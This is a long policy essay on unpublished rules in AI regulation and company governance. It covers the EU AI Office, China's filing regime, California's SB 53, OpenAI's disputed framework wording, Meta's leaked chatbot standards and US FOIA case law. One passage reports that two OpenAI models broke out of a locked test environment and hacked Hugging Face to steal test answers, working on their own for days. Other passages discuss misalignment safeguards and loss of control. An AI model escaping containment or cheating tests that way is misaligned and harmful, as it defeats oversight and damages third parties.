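The ABA Banking Journal (2026), a trade publication, reports that the OCC would set a 25-year limit, after which information might no longer need heightened protection. A letter sent today about a bank's lending model could therefore be kept from the public until 2051.

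### What the EU publishes about advanced AI models

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office a role somewhat like the OCC's. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, though those with models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply. The office gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, test models, require a company to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

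The main rules are public, including the Act and the voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission also publishes guidelines on questions such as which models count as general-purpose and who counts as their provider. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed.

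The safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, those the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk". The chapter's drafters assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would have such models. Each company writes a safety framework and then a report on each model, and sends the full versions to the AI Office.

| Material | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| The Act, the code and the Commission's guidelines | Anyone |
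| Full safety frameworks and model reports | The company and the AI Office, unless the company publishes them |
| Summaries of frameworks and model reports | Anyone, where the code requires publication |
| Reports of serious incidents | The company, the AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities |
| Talks between the AI Office and a company | The participants |
| Meetings of the signatories' taskforce | Members, with short summaries for the public |

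The full model report contains most of what a critic would want. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, the company must justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable, including how large a safety margin it has left, and identify the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must also include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

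The company can leave most of this out of the public summary. The code requires only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, and lets the company remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Even this summary is required only "if and insofar as" it helps assess or reduce systemic risks. The company presumably makes that judgement first, and the AI Office can object.

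Suppose a company reports to the AI Office that its model gave dangerous biological advice in 3 percent of tests, below the company's limit of 5 percent. The AI Office can ask why the limit is 5 percent and read some of the model's answers. The public may learn only that the company tested for biological risks and found them acceptable.

### The Act's confidentiality article

Article 78 of the Act governs what officials may do with the material they receive. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. They must also protect inspections and investigations, national security, legal proceedings and classified material. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* gives the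 full text.

The OCC's secrecy rules restrict American banks as well as the regulator, while Article 78 restricts those who apply the Act. It does not forbid a company to publish its own framework or model report. If OpenAI wanted to release a full report, the main obstacles would be its commercial interests and the risk of helping people misuse the model.

The article also mainly protects what companies tell officials. If the AI Office told a company that five examples per test were not enough for a certain kind of risk, that opinion would not be the company's trade secret, and the office could publish it without naming the company or describing its model. The office might still refuse, arguing that disclosure would interfere with an investigation, but protecting business secrets would not be a good reason on its own.

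### Talks before enforcement

The AI Office intends to begin with talks rather than fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice for checking whether a company complies and for answering its questions. The office had held these talks for a year before it gained its formal powers, and it plans to continue or intensify the talks. It may use its formal powers where the talks are not enough.

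A company in these talks is in much the same position as a bank with a letter from its examiner. It can decline a suggestion, but the same office can later fine it. A bank, however, knows when it has received a matter requiring attention (MRA), because an MRA is a recognised kind of finding with a published test. The Commission has not published a description of what happens after a dialogue, so a company may be less sure whether an AI Office official has stated a requirement or was only exploring an idea.

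Some of the office's enforcement policy is public. In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission promised that if signatories to the code did not carry out every commitment immediately, the office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them. For signatories, the office will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act, and may get more requests for information and access to their models. This policy directs how a law is applied and favours some companies over others, but everyone can read it, and companies can consider the consequences before deciding whether to sign.

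If talks fail, the company gains formal rights under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other firms' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see more, on condition that they do not pass it on.

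But the company has no right to see the Commission's internal documents. If officials had a memo on what counts as an adequate safety margin, the company could not demand it under this procedure, although the Commission could use the memo if necessary to prove an infringement. The company could still argue that the Commission had misread the published Act. It would have more trouble arguing that officials had treated a competitor more leniently, since the evidence would be in the competitor's file.

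When the Commission examines a model, it can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the Commission's evaluators did. This makes it harder for the developer to game the tests. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and then wants to drop the case, it must first let the complainant give its views. The July regulation does not give this right to complainants whose cases never reach formal proceedings.

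### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office also meets the signatories as a group in the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs. The taskforce is meant to help companies apply the code consistently. Membership is voluntary, and most signatories have joined, according to Werner (2026) in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI*. The office has published the members' names and the rules of procedure in a document called the Vademecum. It calls a meeting at least once a year, on its own initiative or when members ask for one.

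Members discuss how to carry out the code's commitments, and they may comment on draft guidance and hear updates on what the regulator expects. A university or small developer outside the group can still respond when the AI Office holds a formal public consultation, but members may have helped to decide what the draft contains before anyone else saw it. The taskforce may also gather opinions from outsiders, but it does not have to.

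The AI Office has promised to register the meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, illustrates how much outsiders can learn. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) lists three main subjects: how companies can study the use of their models after release, what they must disclose about the programs that collect web pages for training, and "marginal-risk" clauses.

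A marginal-risk clause lets a company reconsider its safety measures if a competitor releases a dangerous model. The company might argue that its own model adds little danger once a similar one is available. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office says companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

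This is a supervisory expectation, and it matters because competition between labs is a likely reason for a company to relax its precautions. The public knows the general position, but the reports of the meeting do not explain what would make circumstances exceptional or which safeguards would be appropriate. The office may have explained this to the members, or it may not have decided yet.

There is no public evidence that the AI Office has a hidden set of instructions for applying the code. It has published its main guidelines, can issue more, and acknowledges that it talks to companies in private. But unpublished rules could develop from those talks. If officials tell one company in March that a test is too weak, and tell two others the same thing in June, they have begun to apply a general rule, even if no one has written it down. A company that releases its first advanced model the next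 year would benefit from knowing that rule.

### China's registration of generative AI

China has a published standard for generative AI, and officials decide whether a service meets it. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, handles this with its provincial offices. Officials call the process filing, but in practice it works much like a licence, because a company cannot lawfully launch such a service without it.

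The standard is exact in places. A 2024 technical document, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, plus at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss Chinese politics, history or culture at all.

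These figures are more precise than anything in the EU's code, but a developer cannot tell from them whether its model will pass. The company writes its own questions, and officials then test the model with unpublished questions of their own. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported on a company in Hangzhou whose model failed at the first attempt. An employee told the newspaper that the reason was unclear and that the company had to ask others in the industry what to change. The model passed the second time, after a process that took months.

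One company's experience cannot show how officials treat the hundreds of others that have filed, but it is consistent with the system's design. The regulator publishes the names of services that complete the process, so customers can check whether a service is registered, but not its questions, the models' scores or its reasons for rejecting companies.

Chinese officials also direct companies outside the filing process. In February 2023, before the interim measures existed, Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer the public access to ChatGPT. Everyone else had to learn of the instruction from the press. Reports like this show that officials direct companies privately, but not how often, since the companies have little reason to talk about it.

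### Reading, contesting and comparing decisions

Companies in all three systems can read the general rules, which puts them in a better position than Soviet believers. They differ in how much they can learn about their own cases. An American bank receives a written finding and, under the new rule, the basis for it. A company in a dispute with the European Commission gets comparable information with the preliminary findings, but no published rule guarantees it written reasons during the earlier talks. The Hangzhou company seems to have learned little more than that it had failed.

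A bank can appeal an examiner's finding within the agency and can now quote the agency's manual in its appeal, but it may hesitate to argue with examiners who will be back next year. A company that the European Commission fines can go to the EU's Court of Justice, but one that changes its model after a private conversation has no decision to challenge. A Chinese developer's practical course is to adjust the model and apply again.

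Companies everywhere have difficulty comparing decisions because each has only its own files, while the regulator has them all. The OCC's ombudsman reduces the problem a little by publishing anonymised summaries of banks' appeals, so other banks can learn how the agency settled a dispute. The AI Office could do the same with its compliance dialogues, but only five to fifteen companies fall under the safety rules, so readers could often guess which one a summary described.

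## Company rules that decide how public safety commitments are met

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The relevant unpublished instructions here are the ones a company gives its own staff.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis for the California Assembly described it as a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than a 2024 bill the governor had vetoed. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

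Such a company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must include summaries of the company's catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A company may change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

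Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to ZwillGen. The company has to justify what it removes, as Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes, and it must keep the full text for five years. If the attorney general later doubts a redaction, the full text should still be available for comparison.

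That safeguard covers only text removed from a document the company had to publish. A memo on how staff should interpret the framework is not part of the framework, so the company does not have to redact it, mention it or keep it.

Companies give other material to the state but not to the public. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the legislature's digest of the law, describes how companies confidentially send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Nobody can obtain these summaries through a public-records request.

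SB 53 also forbids a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, and the exemption does not cover it. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

These provisions make a company's interpretation of its own text legally important. Suppose a developer promises that outside experts will test every high-risk model before release, and its lawyers decide that a test of last month's version is good enough. Whether the company has kept its promise or broken the law depends on whether the lawyers are right. If they are wrong, its statement that it complied is also false, though perhaps excusable. The company can settle on its interpretation in two paragraphs of internal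 legal advice that nobody outside will read.

The law also makes vague promises safer for companies than precise ones, because a vague promise has more reasonable interpretations. Earlier versions of the bill would have limited this problem. According to the digest, they required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor each year to assess whether they had substantially followed their own rules. The legislature dropped both requirements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the resulting law as one that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. It lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make.

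### The disputed words in OpenAI's framework

The first public dispute over the law began about five weeks after it took effect. It concerned OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the safeguards the company will use as its models become more dangerous. The framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds in areas such as cybersecurity, and a table lists the capability, its risk and the required safeguards for each threshold.

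In the row for High cyber capability, the risk column first describes criminals automating their attacks. It then describes how a model could get around OpenAI's own controls and leave the company unable to track other risks. That passage begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing them.

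The safeguards column has no such condition. Under one entry, OpenAI must "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when it uses a model internally on a large scale. The entry refers to an appendix for details. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that label. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), ends a passage on internal deployment with a note that OpenAI had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex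 had that autonomy, and it promised clearer wording in future versions of the framework.

OpenAI published its interpretation almost ten months after the framework, on the same day it released the first model the interpretation affected. Even a careful reader of the framework could not have known about the interpretation on 4 February.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It argued that OpenAI's framework required the safeguards for any model at the High cyber threshold, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it was confident it had complied.

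The interpretation mattered because, if the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI was apparently not ready to show that it had them. It was monitoring its employees' use of the model, but it reviewed the activity afterwards and did not block anything as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

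### Which reading fits the text

OpenAI's best argument is about the purpose of the safeguards, a kind of argument Fuller would have recognised. Each row of the table lists a capability, the risk it creates, and the safeguards against that risk. The only misalignment risk in the row in question depends on long-range autonomy. If a model can't act alone for long, it can't carry out a long campaign against its developer, so there is little for the safeguard to prevent.

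The Midas Project can reply that OpenAI explicitly limited other safeguards in the same row, for instance by requiring protection against misuse only "for external deployment", and could have added a few words about autonomy to the disputed entry. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The appendix that the entry cites is probably better evidence than either point. It lists claims that OpenAI can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which it suggests supporting with evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously. Under the appendix, a model's lack of autonomy is one way to satisfy the requirement, and OpenAI would have to demonstrate it, whereas under the February note the requirement never applied.

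That favours the Midas Project, though under both readings a model without long-range autonomy could pass. They differ over how strong the evidence has to be, and OpenAI's evidence was weak. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies, or tests of something related. The one it named, TerminalBench, measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer.

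The rest of the system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80 percent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, and OpenAI said the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of work. But in a separate test by the security firm Irregular, the model solved none of the challenges, which required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

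OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It applied the High cyber label without definite proof that the model reached that threshold, because it could not rule this out. Yet it concluded that the model lacked autonomy even though it had no good test for it. The Midas Project similarly objected that OpenAI could not prove this lack of autonomy, given that an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

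A company spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the proxy results. The group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews each model under the framework. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The members may have judged the question well, but they work for the company whose release depended on the answer. The framework entitles employees to ask for a summary of the group's recommendations, within limits. Outsiders get whatever OpenAI puts in the system card, whose section on cyber safeguards summarizes a longer internal report.

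Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt almost any plan and change it later, provided it follows the current one and is honest about it. OpenAI could have published the amended wording a week before the release, which would have left much less to dispute.

### What the state and OpenAI did next

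The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The same month, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, was setting up a programme to hold AI companies accountable. The state has apparently not announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex, so no court has considered whose interpretation is right.

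In July, two later OpenAI models broke out of a locked test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. They reportedly worked on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston argued that OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy as its reason and asked where the safeguards were. The hack suggests that OpenAI's exception would not have lasted long, though it does not prove that the February model had the same ability.

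The hack also started an argument over the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" without human help. Several experts thought the models had reached it. Johnston agreed, but conceded that the flaws used might not have been severe enough to satisfy the wording. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold, but promised a technical report. In August it classified a forthcoming model, Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity and paused some internal work on it.

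Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

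OpenAI had meanwhile changed which of its documents California law makes binding. In May it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under SB 53. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

In the new document, OpenAI replaced the disputed entry on misalignment safeguards with a promise of "appropriate safety mitigations." If OpenAI relaxed those safeguards now, the attorney general would probably find it harder to show a breach. The document is a public summary of a framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's code of practice, and Californians cannot read the full framework.

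The new document sorts models into three tiers of risk in areas that include cyberattacks and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a Midas Project complaint that OpenAI had not published tiers for any of its three major releases since May, including GPT-6 Astra.

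OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It could point out that the document commits it to using the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and to publishing "details" of its assessments, not necessarily the tiers. But SB 53 requires companies to publish the results of their risk assessments, so if OpenAI assigned tiers, it should probably have published them. If it assigned none, it needs to explain why assigning them was not appropriate or practicable.

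The omission matters little for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had called Astra Critical under the older framework, and the definition of Critical is nearly identical to that of the top cyber tier. But the older framework has no category matching loss of control, so readers cannot work out that tier themselves.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Companies also write rules for what their models may say to users. In August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described Meta's rules in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*. The internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and defined which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products.

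Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to make up claims about a living public figure if it added that they were untrue. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that company policy prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role play between adults and minors. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, but Stone called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with that policy.

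Senior staff had checked the manual, so its examples are harder to dismiss as stray mistakes, though any 200-page document will contain some. Mistakes or not, contractors had to grade answers by those examples. If a parent had complained that a chatbot was flirting with a child, Meta could have cited its published policy and called the conversation a malfunction, even though the manual allowed it.

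Meta removed the passages about romantic conversations with children from its chatbot rules after Reuters asked about them. It said it had not yet revised other passages Reuters had raised, and it declined to provide the new version of the rules. In 2018 the company, then called Facebook, had published its internal rules for moderating users' posts, but it did not publish its chatbot rules.

Two weeks later Meta announced that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or suicide with teenagers or have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version. These changes protected children more directly than publishing the old standards would have, but they came after a leak, a public outcry and a US Senate investigation. Business Insider also relied on a leaked copy when it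 described revised guidelines for Meta's contractors in September 2025.

### The guidance behind a model specification

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Neither document contains every instruction that shapes the models.

In the version of the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it may also give its model, Claude, more specific guidelines. Some guidelines correct Claude where it has been misapplying the constitution, for example by being too cautious about medical advice. Others provide knowledge Claude might lack, such as how to assess an ambiguous cybersecurity request or recognise a common trick for getting around its safeguards. The guidelines should never conflict with the constitution. If they do, Anthropic treats the conflict as a sign that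 it has made a mistake, and the constitution takes precedence.

If Meta had adopted such a rule of precedence, a note permitting romantic conversations with children would have had no authority, however many people had approved it. But the rule works only if somebody notices the conflict. Readers of the constitution can't check guidelines they haven't seen, so they depend on Anthropic's staff or Claude to find any conflicts.

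OpenAI's Model Spec deals with additional instructions mainly by ranking them. Versions from 2025 place OpenAI's system messages, instructions the company can attach to a conversation, below the Spec's most basic rules but above instructions from developers and users. OpenAI has generally not published the system messages it uses in ChatGPT. Anthropic has published the main system messages for its Claude apps since 2024, so users can see at least one layer of instructions beneath its constitution.

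In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explained that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. That is a sensible reason to shorten the text, but it also means that a model's behaviour will depend more on how OpenAI trains its judgement, including which examples OpenAI uses and how it grades answers. For example, a user who reads that a model should show "care" will learn little about how it will respond to a request for help with a risky diet.

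The GPT-5.3-Codex system card gives a better idea of what more detailed guidance looks like. OpenAI sorts requests about hacking into categories, including "low risk dual use", "high risk dual use" (where the same information can help an attacker or a defender) and "harmful actions". The card briefly defines these categories, while a more detailed policy determines where each request belongs. OpenAI updated that policy during testing and wrote that the policy might change again.

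This affects people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI may send suspicious requests to a weaker model, and someone who often makes high-risk requests has to verify their identity to keep full access. In a test on deliberately difficult user prompts, only 37 percent of those the monitor flagged belonged in a restricted category. A security researcher whose request goes to the weaker model can't tell whether the monitor made a mistake or applied the policy correctly.

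OpenAI has a good reason not to publish the whole policy, because an attacker could use it to word requests so they fall just inside the permitted category. It could still tell the researcher which category her request fell into.

### Employees who can see both texts

Employees may be the only people who can compare a company's internal instructions with its public promises, so whether anyone else learns of a conflict depends partly on the rules for reporting violations.

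Some of those rules have been secret too. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or disclose that the agreements existed, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. That October it published its Raising Concerns Policy. Its Preparedness Framework now directs employees to that policy if they suspect a violation of the framework or have concerns about how the company is applying it.

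In its AI Safety Index of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had publicly described parts of its system, including an anonymous way for staff to report violations of its safety framework. But a description leaves out terms an employee would want to check, such as who investigates a complaint about a senior executive.

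SB 53 has since made some protection compulsory. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations of the law or serious dangers to the public. It may not punish them for going to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the law. Ignoring the framework breaks the law, so an engineer who finds an internal memo that contradicts the framework can report the memo.

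Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for protection. The law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A contractor who grades chatbot answers, and who might be the first to notice a rule like Meta's, would generally not qualify. Whistleblower reports are also exempt from public-records requests. This protects the employee, but the public learns about a memo only if the attorney general acts or somebody leaks it.

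### Contradictions, gaps and readings made for the case

Meta's note on romantic conversations with children contradicted its public policy. A rule like this depends on secrecy because the company could not defend it to the people who rely on the public version. The Kostroma officials also hid an instruction from believers while insisting that it contained nothing new. Publication is an effective remedy for such rules, since a reporter's questions alone led Meta to delete the passages.

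OpenAI's detailed policy on hacking requests helps staff decide consistently on borderline cases, which the public categories have to leave open. Similarly, according to the Frontier Governance Framework, staff use the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, and how severe it is, before they consider whether the law requires a report. Both documents could be consistent with everything OpenAI has published and still be too lax. OpenAI could also relax either one without telling anyone, because SB 53's 30-day rule applies to changes in the framework but not to the internal plans beneath it.

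When a company interprets a commitment only as a case arises, there is no earlier document to leak or request, and outsiders learn of the interpretation only if the company explains its decision. OpenAI explained its interpretation in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, which allowed the Midas Project to challenge it within days. A company that had reached the same conclusion without explaining it would have attracted less criticism. If regulators penalise only the companies that explain their decisions, others will learn to publish less.

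It can be difficult to tell from outside whether a company is interpreting its published rules or changing them. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's condition about autonomy contradicted the published framework, while OpenAI said the framework had meant this all along. Dated internal records could help settle the dispute. If OpenAI's staff wrote the condition down in 2025, they had been working from an unpublished instruction for months. If it first appeared in February 2026, the company probably adopted it for the model it was about to release. The attorney general could ask for those records in an investigation, but SB 53's five-year retention rule does not require OpenAI to keep them.

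## What courts have done about unpublished rules

A company can usually keep internal memos about its safety promises private, but public bodies have less freedom to withhold their internal instructions. American courts have ordered agencies to release instructions to their staff. British and European courts have ruled that officials could not rely on rules they had kept from the people affected.

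### The American duty to publish

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, and it also requires agencies to publish some of their rules before anyone asks. They must print their substantive and procedural rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. They must also make available their final opinions in individual cases, the policies and interpretations they have adopted, and any "instructions to staff that affect a member of the public". The current wording, in vLex's *Public Information; Agency Rules, Opinions, Orders, Records, and Proceedings*, requires agencies to provide this second group in electronic form.

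The Soviet instruction of 1961 would have been a clear example of an instruction that affects the public, because it told officials which denominations to turn away.

An agency that does not publish a rule loses some of its power to enforce it. ELR's *Freedom of Information Act* (2011), a summary of the statute, explains that a rule missing from the Federal Register does not bind people who lacked "actual and timely notice" of it. Agencies are similarly limited in using unpublished interpretations or staff manuals against people who had no notice of them.

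Suppose an agency's manual requires inspectors to reject any safety plan that does not name an outside tester, and a company that has never seen the manual submits such a plan. The agency cannot rely on the manual to reject the plan, but it probably could if an inspector had emailed the company a copy the month before. The penalty protects people from surprise, which was Fuller's first concern. It does little for competitors or the public, who would still have to find out that the manual exists and ask for it.

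### Sears and an agency's "working law"

The leading case on internal instructions is the US Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board et al. v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (1975). The board decides disputes about unfair labour practices. Anyone with a grievance could file a charge at one of its 31 regional offices, but the board would hear the case only if its General Counsel, a separate official, filed a complaint. If the General Counsel refused, the case ended, and no court could review the refusal.

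The General Counsel's office in Washington sent regional directors memos on how to handle difficult charges, to keep the regions consistent. In 1971, the regional director in Seattle relied on one of these memos to reject a charge filed by Sears, a chain of department stores. The director told Sears that it had withdrawn too late from a group of employers who bargained jointly. Sears asked for five years of memos on this and related subjects. The General Counsel refused, saying the memos were only guides for regional directors.

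The Court rejected this description. In 1961 the office had told Congress that the memos set "uniform policies" and that without them the law could differ between regions. Uniformity is a good reason to write instructions, and the Court took the office's statement as evidence that the memos were more than advice. It called the reasons behind a policy that an agency has adopted the agency's "working law", and held that the General Counsel had to release the memos that ended a case.

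Whether an agency must release a document depends largely on whether it was written before or after the agency's decision. The Act's fifth exemption protects advice given before a decision, because staff may be less frank if they expect the public to read it. Releasing the agency's reasons after it has decided does much less harm, and the public has more need to know them. An earlier confidential memo also loses this protection if the agency expressly adopts it as its reasoning. This distinction should help Protect Democracy's case against the government's use of the exemption.

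Memos with instructions for a regional director to go ahead with a complaint stayed confidential, because they contained the government's legal strategy and its reasons would come out at the hearing anyway. The ruling therefore made public the decisions that would not have come out at a hearing.

Sears gained little from winning. Its appeal over the rejected charge had succeeded without the memos, and it later dropped the charge. The benefit went to people who filed charges afterwards and could read how the office had treated similar ones.

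The US Supreme Court also left agencies a way around the ruling, since they can keep their reasoning private by writing less of it down. Some memos gave "the circumstances of the case" as the reason for a decision without describing those circumstances, and a lower court had ordered the General Counsel to explain them. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the order because the Act requires agencies to release certain documents but not to write any.

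### Milner and the exemptions that remain

For thirty years agencies could cite the Act's second exemption to withhold staff instructions. It covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In 1981 the federal appeals court in Washington let an agency use it to withhold a manual on surveillance, because publication would have helped people evade the law. Several other courts adopted the same approach.

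Agencies used the exemption for some rules that directly affected outsiders. They withheld a financial regulator's guidelines for settling cases, instructions for processing Medicare claims, and the figures the Department of Education used to flag possible mismanagement of federal money. A college could read the rules on spending that money but not these figures.

The practice ended because of a request for Navy records about storing explosives. The Navy stores munitions on an island in Puget Sound, in Washington State, and in 2003 and 2004 a local resident, Glen Milner, asked for the data and maps it used to keep explosives a safe distance apart. The Navy refused under the second exemption, arguing that disclosure would endanger the base and the people nearby.

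The Supreme Court ruled against the Navy, eight to one, in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "personnel" rules concern matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, which maps of hypothetical explosions do not. The Navy also argued that the exemption covered any internal rule its personnel had to follow. Kagan answered that every agency acts through its personnel, so this reading would cover all internal rules. The Department of Justice says in its *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* that the decision "greatly narrowed" the exemption.

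An agency that wants to withhold a staff instruction must now rely on something else, usually one of these exemptions.

| Exemption | What it protects | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified national security information | The agency must have classified it properly |
| 3 | Records that another statute keeps confidential | Congress must have passed that statute |
| 5 | Advice given before a decision, and lawyers' preparation for litigation | It does not protect final opinions or reasoning the agency has adopted in them |
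| 7 | Some law enforcement records, including guidelines that could help people break the law | The agency must have compiled them for law enforcement, and release must risk a harm listed in the Act |

The seventh exemption still lets agencies withhold some of the material they can no longer withhold under the second exemption after *Milner*. An agency that investigates AI companies could probably withhold guidelines showing how to hide a violation from its investigators. It would have more trouble withholding a definition of "adequate safeguards", since a company would mostly learn from it how to comply.

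The first exemption is probably the most useful to a government that wants to keep an AI rule secret. Kagan pointed out that an agency can generally classify a document even after someone has requested it. The government could therefore have lawfully classified the US review framework after Protect Democracy asked for it, if the contents qualified.

Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, called classification "at best a partial solution". He noted that it takes time and makes it harder to share building plans with local fire departments, and that Congress already thought agencies classified too much. His concern also applies to AI rules, because an agency that can no longer withhold a document for being internal has a reason to classify it. Even companies that need to follow the document may then have trouble getting a copy.

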